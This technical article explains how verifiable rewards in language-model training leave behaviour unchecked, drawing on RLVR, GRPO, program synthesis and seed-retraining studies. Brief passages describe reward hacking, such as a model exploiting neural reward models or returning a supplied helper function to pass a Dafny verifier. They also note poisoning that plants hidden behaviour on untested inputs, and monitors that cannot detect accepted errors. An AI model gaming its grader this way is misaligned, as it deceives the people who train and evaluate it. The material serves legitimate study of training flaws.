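# Underspecification in machine learning and the behavior that verifiable rewards leave unchecked

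## What a verifiable reward reads and what it ignores

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models using a computer program that grades their work. The model answers a math question or writes code, the program checks the final answer or runs the code against tests, and training increases the probability of the responses that passed. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe for turning a pretrained model into an assistant. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 is a better-known example. Guo, Yang and colleagues report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) that an early version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition during this training.

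A grader like this checks a small part of what the model produces. A test suite compares a few return values, and an answer checker compares one number. The rest of the response can vary without changing the grade, and so can the model's behavior on prompts outside training. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification, a term they used for image classifiers and medical models before RLVR existed.

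A policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each prompt $x$ a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$. The response is everything the model writes, including the reasoning trace that comes before the final answer. A verifier is a program that turns a response into a reward $R(x,y)$, usually 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". In the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward came from a second neural network trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced that network with a verifier. Guo and colleagues also avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks, because they had observed that policies learn to exploit such models in long training runs.

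RLVR searches for the policy with the highest expected reward, which Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, write as

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\,[R(x,y)],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of training prompts. With rewards of 0 and 1 this is simply the probability that the verifier accepts.

### Two small tasks

Two invented tasks will serve as examples throughout. The coding task asks for a function `dedupe(items)` that returns a list without its repeats, keeping the first occurrence of each item and leaving the order as it was. The verifier runs three tests and pays 1 only if all three pass:

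```python
dedupe([]) == []
dedupe([1, 1, 2]) == [1, 2]
dedupe([3, 5, 5, 7]) == [3, 5, 7]
```

The word problem reads, "A baker fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each and then sells 20 rolls. How many rolls remain?" The verifier takes the last number in the response and compares it with the label, 16. *Tulu 3* graded school word problems in much the same way.

| | `dedupe` | Rolls |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier reads | three return values | the last number in the response |
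| The verifier ignores | return values on every other input; speed and memory use, within any time limit; side effects such as writing a file; names, comments, the surrounding explanation; the reasoning trace | every step before the last number; language, length and tone; units; any false or harmful statement along the way |

Serious training runs check more than this. According to the supplementary information for *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the competition programs had to pass a large set of hidden test cases that covered performance as well as correctness. Such tests move some items from the lower row of the table to the upper one, but some items always remain in the lower row.

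### One training step

Guo and colleagues trained with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Each step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 32 questions and 16 responses to each question, 512 responses in all. With `dedupe` as the question, the step goes like this:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to the prompt.
2. The verifier scores each one. Say 4 pass and 12 fail, so the rewards are four 1s and twelve 0s.
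3. The algorithm subtracts the group mean, 0.25. Passing responses now stand at +0.75 and failing ones at −0.25.
4. It divides by the group's standard deviation, about 0.43. The result is the advantage $A_i$ of each response: about +1.73 for a pass and −0.58 for a failure.
5. It adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lower the probability of the others. A clipping rule limits how much any one response can contribute once its probability has moved far from its old value.

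In one line, for a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

The division in step 4 gives responses in lopsided groups more weight than responses in mixed ones. If only 1 response in 16 passes, for example, its advantage is about 3.87. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias and mentions a 2025 proposal to drop the division, though this also weakens the signal from hard questions that the model has only just begun to solve.

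The four passing programs all receive an advantage of +1.73, even if they are quite different from one another. The verifier returns one bit for each response, and GRPO turns it into a single advantage shared by every token. The comments, variable names and reasoning trace of a passing response are therefore reinforced as strongly as the line of code that made the tests pass.

If all 16 responses pass, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. The reward on this prompt then no longer affects which mixture of passing programs the policy produces.

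One other term in the objective does respond to properties that the verifier ignores. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree. If a reference model writes one of two programs 90% of the time and the trained policy writes each half the time, the divergence is about 0.51. A KL penalty subtracts $\beta$ times this divergence from the objective, which discourages the policy from drifting away from the reference model, usually the model before this training. The penalty was weak in the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run because $\beta$ was 0.001 and the team replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

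### Many policies, one reward

Here are three programs that earn full reward on `dedupe`.

```python
def dedupe(items):                      # program A
    out = []
    for x in items:
        if x not in out:
            out.append(x)
    return out

def dedupe(items):                      # program B
    return list(dict.fromkeys(items))

def dedupe(items):                      # program C
    return sorted(set(items))
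```

A and B meet the task's requirements. C sorts the list, so it turns `[2, 1, 2]` into `[1, 2]` instead of `[2, 1]`. It passes all three tests because their lists are already in ascending order.

The accepted set of a prompt, $A_x = \{y : R(x,y)=1\}$, contains every response to which the verifier gives full reward. For `dedupe`, it contains A, B, C, every version of them with different names or comments, and every reasoning trace that could come before them. Moya and colleagues divide this set into correct responses and accepted errors, and point out that the objective depends only on the total probability a policy places on the set, not on how the policy distributes that probability within it.

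Two policies are reward-equivalent if they earn the same expected reward on the training prompts. On `dedupe`, a policy that always writes A, one that always writes C, and one that picks A or C at random with equal probability are all reward-equivalent. This condition is loose, since two policies can each pass 80% of the time and fail on different prompts. The equivalence is clearest when, on each prompt, both policies have the same chance of passing. *Tulu 3* contains an approximate example from real training. In its experiments, RLVR on word problems could reach the same level of reward on the training prompts from a weaker or a stronger starting model, but the stronger one usually gave better results on test problems.

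A training process is underspecified when it could return many models that score similarly on its checks but differ elsewhere. This definition follows D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), whose paper *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* focuses on ordinary prediction models, where the check is accuracy on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They compare underspecification to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. For example, $x + y = 10$ has infinitely many solutions, and a procedure that checks only whether the equation holds has no basis for preferring one. A later section covers their experiments, which retrained models changing only the random seed.

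Unchecked behavior, finally, is anything a policy does that can change without changing its reward.

### Where the freedom lies

In RLVR, the reward does not determine the properties of a response that the verifier doesn't check, how submitted code behaves on untested inputs, or how the policy behaves on prompts that never appear in training.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward checked the final answer and whether the reasoning was between the right tags, but not what language the reasoning was in. The model's traces sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of its base model's training data. For DeepSeek-R1, the team added a reward equal to the share of words in the trace that were in the target language. This made the traces more readable but the model slightly worse at its tasks, which suggests that some of the mixing may have helped it reach right answers. A property that the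 verifier does not check directly can still affect how often the policy passes, and training then puts indirect pressure on it. Strictly, such a property is unchecked only to the extent that it can vary without lowering the reward.

Untested inputs matter for code because someone will later run the program on other data, whereas the answer to the baker problem is just the number 16. The three tests check `dedupe` on only three of infinitely many possible inputs. For some of the others, the task statement determines the correct output, and program C gets those wrong. For the rest, the correct output is less clear. The task statement doesn't mention nested lists, for example. Given `[[1], [1]]`, program A returns `[[1]]`, while program B stops with an error because Python's dictionaries cannot use lists as keys. Inputs like these would be a natural place for someone to plant a hidden behavior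 by tampering with training, an attack known as poisoning.

During training, verifiers don't score a policy's behavior on prompts outside its training set. *Tulu 3* trained on roughly 30,000 prompts, all math problems or instructions with checkable constraints, and DeepSeek's math questions left out proofs because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. But the same parameters produce all of a model's behavior, so training on word problems also changes its behavior on other prompts. In the 8-billion-parameter *Tulu 3* model, accuracy on word problems rose from 84.3 to 87.6 during RLVR, while the average over six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5. These changes are small, come from a single final model, and may be partly noise. However, *Tulu 3* also reports that some runs with still higher word-problem scores tended to do worse on other measures.

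A similar problem occurs outside language models. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026) compared agents that had to reach a goal without falling into a hole, under a specification that also included a clause about resets. The agents had equal returns, but some exercised the reset clause while others satisfied it only because they never encountered the situation it covers. A perfect score doesn't show what this second group would do in that situation.

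### Verifier error is a separate matter

Underspecification and a faulty verifier are different problems, though they are easy to confuse. Programs A and B are both correct, so the verifier should accept both, even though they differ in style and speed. On a million distinct items, A needs about 500 billion comparisons, while B takes one pass. Program C is a false positive, meaning a wrong response that the verifier accepts. All three programs enlarge the accepted set, but a perfect verifier would remove only C. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the common textbook view that RLVR can fail only if a model finds solutions that pass without being correct. This view covers program C but leaves out everything that can differ between correct responses.

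The opposite error is a false negative, in which the verifier rejects a correct response. In the baker problem, the checker rejects the correct answer "16 of the 36 rolls remain" because the last number is 36. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects 12/36 when the answer key has 1/3. False negatives shrink the set of accepted responses, and they can do more harm than leaving behavior unchecked. If the answer key for the baker problem mistakenly gave 18, the reward would favor that wrong answer in every training run. D'Amour and colleagues call the corresponding case in prediction a structural failure. They distinguish it from underspecification, where a good model scores as well as any other but the process may still return a bad one.

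False positives have two sources. Sometimes the checking program applies its own standard incorrectly. In other cases it works as written, but the standard doesn't cover the whole task, as with the three tests that accept C. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) makes this distinction for rewards that come from written rubrics and model judges, on the grounds that a better judge fixes only the first problem. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives an example of the second. It trained a model to write programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that code meets a formal contract. Some prompts contained a helper function that already gave the answer, and the model learned to return the helper. The verifier correctly proved that the code met the contract, but the model had not written the algorithm that the exercise was for.

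Whether a flaw in a response counts as an error or只 a matter of style depends on how the task is defined. A response to the baker problem might say "12 + 4 = 16" without any reason for the 4. If the task is to produce the right number, this response is correct, though its trace is odd and unchecked. It is a false positive if the task is to solve the problem soundly, and *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for verifiers, classifies flawed derivations with matching answers this way. Anyone who reports a false positive rate therefore has to say which standard they used.

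Moya and colleagues prove that if the verifier is the only source of feedback and never rejects a correct response, the full record of a training run (prompts, responses, rewards, even gradients) has the same statistical distribution whether all accepted responses are correct or some are errors. A monitor that has only this record therefore can't distinguish the two cases. A person who reads program C and knows what the program was supposed to do can spot the fault in a minute, but only by using information that the reward never contained.

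## Estimating how many behaviors earn the same reward

The accepted set for `dedupe` is infinite, but a trained model will never write most of the programs in it, and many of them differ only in ways that don't matter. A useful estimate of the free space has to account for how likely each response is and which differences are important.

### The set of reward-equivalent policies

Let $p_\pi(x)=\pi(A_x\mid x)$ be the probability that policy $\pi$ passes on prompt $x$. With rewards of 0 and 1, the policies that earn the same expected reward as $\pi$ are

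$$E(\pi)=\{\pi' : \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[p_{\pi'}(x)]=\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[p_\pi(x)]\}.$$

A stricter version contains only the policies with $p_{\pi'}(x)=p_\pi(x)$ on every training prompt. To see where these policies can still differ, split each one into its passing and failing responses:

$$\pi(y \mid x)=p_\pi(x)\,q_\pi(y \mid x)+(1-p_\pi(x))\,f_\pi(y \mid x).$$

Here $q_\pi$ is the distribution of responses given that they pass, and $f_\pi$ is the distribution given that they fail. Two strictly equivalent policies have the same $p$ on the training prompts, but their $q$ and $f$ can be completely different, and so can their behavior on other prompts.

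A policy can divide its probability between two accepted responses in infinitely many ways and earn the same reward. The number of possibilities becomes finite if responses have a maximum length and each policy gives one fixed response per prompt. There are then $|A_{x_1}|\times\dots\times|A_{x_N}|$ ways to earn full reward on $N$ training prompts, where $A_{x_i}$ is the set of accepted responses to prompt $x_i$.

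Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from observed behavior, faces the converse problem that many rewards fit one policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any observed behavior. Joar Skalse and colleagues later worked out, for several kinds of behavioral data, which changes to a reward leave the data unchanged.

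### Counting functions

A function that takes 8 bits and returns 1 bit has $2^8=256$ possible inputs and two possible outputs for each, so there are $2^{256}$ such functions, or about $10^{77}$. Each test on a new input fixes one output, which halves the number of functions that remain. Twenty such tests leave $2^{236}$ functions, or about $10^{71}$, and 255 tests leave two.

These numbers make testing look much less useful than it is, because nearly all of the $2^{236}$ remaining functions are arbitrary tables of outputs. Fewer than $2^{200}$ programs are shorter than 200 bits, or 25 characters of plain text, so in any programming language, at most about one in 69 billion of these functions has a program that short. Functions that people ask for, such as "return the last bit" or "return 1 if the number is above 100", have short programs in any reasonably compact language. So do most of the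 mistakes a model might plausibly make on such tasks. To produce a typical remaining function, a model would have to write out more than 200 arbitrary bits, which a model trained on human code would almost never do.

### Version spaces in programming by example

Researchers in programming by example faced this problem long before RLVR. The user of such a system supplies a few input-output pairs, and a synthesizer searches a small programming language for a program that matches them all. Given the pairs 2→4, 3→9 and 4→16, it might return `x * x` or `x * (x * 1)`. According to *Towards Bottom-Up Enumeration in miniKanren via Pruning and Memoization* (2026), these systems typically return the first match they find, and the user adds examples if the result is wrong.

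Tom Mitchell introduced the term version space in the 1970s for the set of hypotheses that fit the data seen so far. In *PBD using version space algebra*, a paper on teaching computers by demonstration, the version space contains all functions in a given language that fit the examples. It is much like an accepted set for a restricted language, except that its members are functions instead of full responses.

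Wang, Baluta and colleagues (2021), in *SynGuar*, tracked how the number of consistent programs falls as examples accumulate. The task was to find the first four words in a string and replace the characters between them with commas. Their counts are upper bounds:

| Examples seen | Consistent programs, at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | about $10^{42}$ |
| 2 | about $10^{20}$ |
| 3 | about $10^{12}$ |
| 4 or 5 | 304,128 |
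| 6 | 864 |
| 7 | 216 |
| 8, 9 or 10 | 144 |
| 11 | 36 |
| 12 | 18 |

Some examples removed a great many programs, but the fifth, ninth and tenth removed none. After two examples, the synthesizer returned a program that copied the first two characters instead of the first word, because the first separator happened to come after two characters in both examples. It was still returning wrong programs after nine examples.

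Other systems give very different counts. For 50 spreadsheet tasks, Singh and Gulwani's *Learning Semantic String Transformations from Examples* (2012) typically found between $10^{10}$ and $10^{30}$ expressions that matched the user's examples. *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017), which used short functional programs on strings, lists and streams, often found thousands or tens of thousands of matching programs. The count depends heavily on what the language can express and on whether different expressions for the same function are counted separately.

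The larger numbers come from multiplying independent choices. *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* (Singh and Gulwani, 2015) describes a user who wants to put "Mr." before each name in a column and gives one example, "Roger" → "Mr. Roger". The spreadsheet tool FlashFill finds over 1,000 ways to get the "r" of "Mr." from the letters of "Roger", and over 10,000 ways to get the name itself. These two choices alone make more than ten million programs. Every program that takes the "r" from the name is wrong. For example, one that takes it from the fifth letter would turn "Simon" into "Mn. Simon".

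Despite such counts, the tools need few examples. In the 2012 experiments, 35 of the 50 tasks needed only one example, because the system ranked smaller programs with fewer constants above the others. The 2015 paper replaced a hand-written ranking with a learned one, which cut the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48 across more than 175 tasks. The examples rule out the same programs under either ranking, so the improvement came entirely from choosing better among the programs that remained. A language model's counterpart to this ranking is the probability it gives each response.

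### The entropy of passing responses

Entropy takes these probabilities into account. For the passing responses to a prompt, it is

$$H(q_\pi)=-\sum_{y \in A_x} q_\pi(y \mid x)\,\log_2 q_\pi(y \mid x),$$

measured in bits. To work an example, add a fourth solution to the three from the previous section:

```python
def dedupe(items):                      # program D
    seen = set()
    out = []
    for x in items:
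        if x not in seen:
            seen.add(x)
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

Suppose a policy writes program A 20% of the time, B 10%, and C and D 5% each, and fails the other 60% of the time. It passes with probability 0.4. Dividing by 0.4 gives the frequencies among passing responses: 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is

$$0.5\times 1+0.25\times 2+0.125\times 3+0.125\times 3=1.75 \text{ bits}.$$

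This is the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to identify the program, if one asks first whether it is A, then B, then C. The effective number of choices is $2^{1.75}\approx 3.4$, slightly below 4 because the policy picks some programs more often than others. A policy that picked uniformly among the $2^{236}$ functions would have an entropy of 236 bits, so the raw count is the special case in which every possibility is equally likely.

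Estimating the entropy involves sampling many responses to the same prompt, discarding those that fail, grouping the rest by behavior, and putting the observed frequencies into the formula. Estimates from small samples tend to be too low. With 16 passing responses, the estimate can't exceed 4 bits, and there is an 85% chance of missing a behavior that appears in 1% of the policy's passing responses.

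The result also depends on which policy one samples. A trained policy that always writes program C has zero entropy, even though the reward would also have allowed one that always writes A. It makes more sense to estimate how much freedom the reward leaves by sampling the model before training. The distribution of its passing responses is also the closest policy to that model that always passes, in a sense that a later section explains.

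Finally, entropy gives little weight to rare events, however serious they are. If one passing program in a thousand also deleted a file, whether a program deleted the file would account for only about 0.011 bits of the entropy.

### Which differences count

The figure of 1.75 bits treats two programs as different if they use different algorithms. Other definitions give other results for the same policy:

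| Differences counted | Groups and probabilities | Entropy (bits) | Effective choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, names and comments, with 1,000 equally likely wordings of each program | 4,000 texts | 11.72 | about 3,360 |
| Algorithm | A 0.5; B 0.25; C 0.125; D 0.125 | 1.75 | 3.4 |
| Output or error on lists of integers and lists of lists | A 0.5; B and D 0.375; C 0.125 | 1.41 | 2.6 |
| Output on lists of integers | A, B and D 0.875; C 0.125 | 0.54 | 1.5 |
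| Length of the output on lists of integers | all four 1 | 0 | 1 |

B and D share a group in the third row because both stop with an error on lists of lists. The last row would suit someone who uses `dedupe` only to count distinct integers. Program C puts the integers in the wrong order but returns the right number of them, so the choice of program doesn't matter for this user.

*Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples* (Gulwani, 2011) describes a similar situation, in which one program for extracting phone numbers accepts any characters between the hyphens and another accepts only digits. If both programs give the same output on every row of the user's spreadsheet, the user doesn't need to choose between them.

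This reasoning works only as long as the inputs stay the same. One of Gulwani's colleagues wanted to keep the visit counts for web addresses in a "pictures" directory and set the others to zero. The synthesized program checked for six slashes in the address, which gave the correct results because the addresses with six slashes in the colleague's data were exactly the ones in the "pictures" directory. The program would go wrong if someone created an equally deep folder elsewhere on the site.

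Differences in the wording of math solutions are a poor guide to differences in method. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 17 annotators judge whether pairs of correct solutions used the same approach. Two annotators judged each of the 80 pairs and agreed on 80% of them. Standard measures based on shared phrases or text embeddings often contradicted these judgments, partly because correct solutions to a problem share much of their setup, and partly because rewording can make one method look like two.

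Lee and colleagues then used a language model to group correct solutions by approach, after finding that it agreed with the human labels 85% of the time. Sixteen correct solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model contained 2.30 distinct approaches on average before training with GRPO and 1.79 afterwards. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 1.96 and 1.76. The problems were chosen because they have at least three workable approaches, so ordinary problems may allow less variety.

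Adding a reward for varied text kept the text varied, but the number of approaches in the smaller model fell to 1.52. When the team instead rewarded variety as judged by a second language model, the number fell further, to between 1.43 and 1.50 by the original judge's count. The second judge gave higher figures for the same models. Any automatic way of counting approaches has blind spots, and training a model to raise the count can make it unreliable.

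*Beyond Pass@k* (Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity between programs with JPlag, a plagiarism detector that largely ignores variable names and formatting. JPlag rated two sample programs with the same structure but different names as identical (1.00). Their word overlap was 0.45, lower than the 0.56 for a pair with different control structures.

Across 2,745 comparisons of a prompt before and after training, ordinary RLVR reduced diversity, as measured by JPlag, in 57.2% of cases and increased it in 36.1%. The average change was small, at −0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. The measure covers all sampled programs, including those that fail, so part of the drop may reflect fewer and less varied failures. Adding a reward for dissimilar programs increased diversity in 77.4% of cases. It also raised the average chance of passing by 16.4 percentage points, compared with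 9.5 for ordinary RLVR, so passing more often does not seem to require a loss of diversity.

### From one prompt to many

A policy samples its responses to different prompts independently, so entropies add across prompts and the effective numbers of choices multiply. At 1.75 bits per prompt, 10 prompts give 17.5 bits, or about 185,000 effective combinations, and 100 prompts give 175 bits, or about $5\times10^{52}$.

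This measures how varied one policy's responses are. It can greatly overstate how many different models a training process might return, because the same parameters produce all of a model's responses. Suppose training settles on one of four programming styles, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, and the model uses that style on all 100 prompts. The uncertainty about which model training will return is only 1.75 bits. If training settled the style independently for each prompt, the uncertainty would be 175 bits. Real training presumably falls between these two cases, and the most direct way to find out where is to train several models and compare them.

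### What random tests can establish

A user of a program may care less about how many alternatives passed the tests than about how often this one will fail. Suppose a program fails on a fraction $\epsilon$ of real inputs. If a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from the same distribution as the real ones, the program passes all the tests with probability $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate compatible with a perfect result at 95% confidence:

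$$\epsilon_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 20 tests, the limit is 13.9%, and for 1,000 tests it is 0.30%. When the number of tests n is large, the limit is close to $3/n$. A program that fails more often than the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. This does not mean that a program that passed has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on how common bad programs were to begin with.

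This bound is compatible with the earlier count because it applies to a program that someone fixed before drawing the tests. A failure rate of 13.9% on 8-bit inputs means about 35 wrong answers out of 256, whereas most of the $2^{236}$ functions that agree with 20 tests are wrong on about half of the remaining inputs. If a program fixed in advance were wrong on half of all inputs, it would pass 20 random tests about once in a million attempts. But a search through all $2^{256}$ functions would find an enormous number that passed by luck.

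RLVR is also a search, because training uses the test results to decide which programs to make more likely. Wang and colleagues use a classic result from learning theory that covers this case. A program with a failure rate above $\epsilon$ passes $m$ random tests with probability at most $(1-\epsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\epsilon m}$. If the search considers a set $H$ of programs, the probability that any bad one passes is less than $|H|e^{-\epsilon m}$. This is below $\delta$ whenever

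$$m>\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln|H|+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

In the comma task, 18 programs remained after 12 examples. The formula requires 137 further examples, 149 in total, for a failure rate of at most 5% with 98% confidence. Of 16 tasks of this kind, the synthesizer found the correct program for 14 when it collected as many examples as the formula required, and for none when it used four random examples.

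If one applies the formula to all $2^{256}$ functions on 8 bits, it asks for 3,628 random tests, though only 256 different inputs exist. The raw count is misleading here too, because the formula treats the strangest table of outputs as seriously as the simplest rule. A weighted version avoids this. Give each behavior $h$ a weight $P(h)$ before drawing the tests, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a share $\delta P(h)$ of the total error probability. The required number of tests then becomes

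$$m>\frac{1}{\epsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The weights could be the probabilities with which the model produces each behavior before training. For a behavior that it produces one time in eight, 120 tests are enough for the same guarantee, and for one that it produces one time in a million, 355 are enough. Random tests can therefore constrain even a very flexible model quite well, provided that the weights are fixed before the model sees the tests.

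All of these bounds require tests drawn independently from the same distribution as real inputs, and people rarely write test suites that way. On a list of five different numbers in random order, program C gives the right answer only if the numbers are ascending, a 1 in 120 chance. It would pass three such tests about once in 1.7 million attempts, but it passes all three actual tests because their lists are ascending. A later section covers measurements of how large the gaps in real test suites are.

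Passing even properly random tests bounds only the average failure rate. A program that fails on one input in a million will pass 1,000 random tests 99.9% of the time. This may be acceptable if real inputs keep arriving at random, but it does not protect against an adversary who knows the failing input and can supply it.

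## Retraining a model and comparing the copies off-distribution

A single trained model can't show whether its training process determined a behavior or left it to chance, so D'Amour and colleagues trained the same model many times, changing only the seed. The seed is the number that fixes a training run's random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data. If the copies score about the same on ordinary tests but behave differently on other kinds of input, the training process did not determine how the model behaves on those inputs.

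### The procedure

1. Train several copies of the model, changing only the seed or some other detail that shouldn't matter.
2. Score every copy on held-out data from the training distribution, and confirm that the scores are nearly equal.
3. Run stress tests on all the copies. A stress test is an evaluation built to expose a specific behavior that ordinary held-out testing does not constrain.
4. Judge whether the variation in the stress-test results is evidence of underspecification.

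In the last step, D'Amour and colleagues looked at three properties of the variation. The first is its size, compared with the spread of the ordinary scores or with an outside yardstick such as the gap between different architectures. The second is whether the ordinary score predicts it. If the copies that did slightly better on held-out data also did better on the stress test, the copies were not really equivalent, and picking the one with the best held-out score would solve the problem. The paper measures this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the copies in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. Third, the variation should be systematic, meaning it comes from lasting differences between the copies rather than luck with particular test inputs.

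Suppose five RLVR runs on coding tasks like `dedupe` all pass 90% of held-out tasks, but the tests for those tasks use only ascending lists. On lists in random order, two of the models are right 85% of the time and the other three 20% of the time. This gap doesn't show up in the held-out scores, and with a few hundred test lists it is too large to be due to chance.

Stress tests come in three kinds:

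| Kind | What the tester does | Example from D'Amour and colleagues | Version for `dedupe` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratified | Splits the ordinary test set by some feature and scores each part | Accuracy of a skin-condition classifier for each skin type | Separate scores for lists of numbers and lists of words |
| Shifted | Draws test inputs from a changed distribution | Photographs with added pixelation or simulated snow | Lists in random order |
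| Contrastive | Changes an input in a specified way and compares the outputs | Sentences that differ only in "a man" or "a woman" | `[1, 2]` and `[2, 1]`, which should give different outputs |

Stratified and shifted tests produce averages, which can hide a specific fault. The contrastive test on `[1, 2]` and `[2, 1]` exposes the fault in program C, because C returns `[1, 2]` for both.

### Telling underspecification from structural failure

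In a structural failure, the training data favor the wrong behavior. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The marks reflect a doctor's opinion, so a model that ignores them does worse on held-out images. Every well-trained copy would probably use the marks and fail in the same way on unmarked skin.

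Copies trained by an underspecified process have the fault to different degrees. One of the paper's cases is a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Hospitals usually run the relevant blood test in the morning and repeat it at other hours for patients who need closer monitoring, so the time of a test is a clue to how worried the staff were. Fifteen copies, trained with different seeds and three variants of the architecture, had similar held-out scores. When the team shifted the time of day in the test records and removed blood tests that play no direct part in the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between copies. In a preliminary experiment, a model trained without the timestamps matched the original held-out performance, so the model could use the time of day but did not need to.

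This difference affects the choice of remedy. A structural failure calls for different data or a different objective, and fixing it may lower held-out accuracy. For underspecification, an added constraint can in principle remove the fault without lowering it.

### Three models simple enough to analyze

In a small model, one can see exactly where the freedom comes from. A standard model of epidemics has a transmission rate $\beta$ and an average infectious period $D$. The number of infected people $I$ changes at the rate

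$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I-\frac{I}{D},$$

where $S$ people out of $N$ are still susceptible. Early on, $S$ is almost equal to $N$, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta-1/D$. Early case counts fix this difference and nothing else. A disease with $\beta=0.3$ per day and a ten-day infectious period grows at 0.2 per day, and so does one with $\beta=1.2$ and a one-day period. But the largest share of the population infected at once is $1-(1+\ln \beta D)/(\beta D)$, which is about 30% for the ten-day disease and 1.5% for the one-day disease.

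D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to simulated early data by gradient descent. The starting value of $D$ determined which of the matching pairs the search returned, and the resulting forecasts of the peak differed by orders of magnitude. Fitting the same early data more carefully would not help. Real forecasters use outside information, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus.

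The second example is a one-layer neural network with random features, $f_W(x)=\theta^{\top}\sigma(Wx)$. Training fits the weights $\theta$ but keeps the random matrix $W$ fixed. In the limit of a large network and a large dataset, two networks with independently drawn matrices have the same error on ordinary data, but their functions are nearly as different as they can be at that error. D'Amour and colleagues chose a small vector to harm one network and added it to every test input. That network's error roughly tripled, while the error of a network with an independently drawn matrix barely changed. The harmful direction depends on the random matrix, which will matter for judging what an attacker could do.

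The third example uses linear models that predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so researchers group them into clusters and keep one variant from each. The team built 1,000 predictors with different choices of variant. All did about equally well on British participants in a large health database, but their performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British. The rank correlation between the predictors' performance on the two groups was only 0.135. A predictor using the variants chosen by a standard software tool did slightly better than those using random choices on British participants, but no better on non-British participants.

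### Image classifiers and early language models

The larger experiments from 2019 and 2020 used models that are now old, but they are still the clearest demonstrations of the procedure. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, from scratch on the ImageNet photo collection. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier, by starting each copy from the same model, already trained on 300 million images, and training it further. The table gives the average accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation between copies in parentheses.

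| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| Familiar objects in unusual settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50 copy's accuracy by 56 points. All the copies share most of that drop, so changing the seed would not fix it. The evidence of underspecification is the standard deviation across copies, which was 2.4 points on pixelated images, more than twenty times that on ordinary images. If the accuracies were normally distributed, the best and worst of 50 copies would typically differ by about 11 points.

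BiT did better on every test. All 30 of its copies shared the same pretrained model, but they still varied by 1.9 points when the contrast changed. The ordinary score was mostly a poor guide to the results on corrupted images. For BiT, it was somewhat useful for predicting results on ObjectNet, with a rank correlation of 0.47, though the 95% interval runs from 0.13 to 0.71.

For text, the team trained five copies of BERT, a language model from 2018, and adapted each one 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The team then tested whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking". They repeated this for many occupations and compared the differences in similarity with the share of women in each occupation. The correlation ranged from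 0.3 to 0.7 across models that differed only in their random seeds. A model's accuracy was only weakly correlated with the strength of its gender associations (rank correlation 0.21), so the task did not require them.

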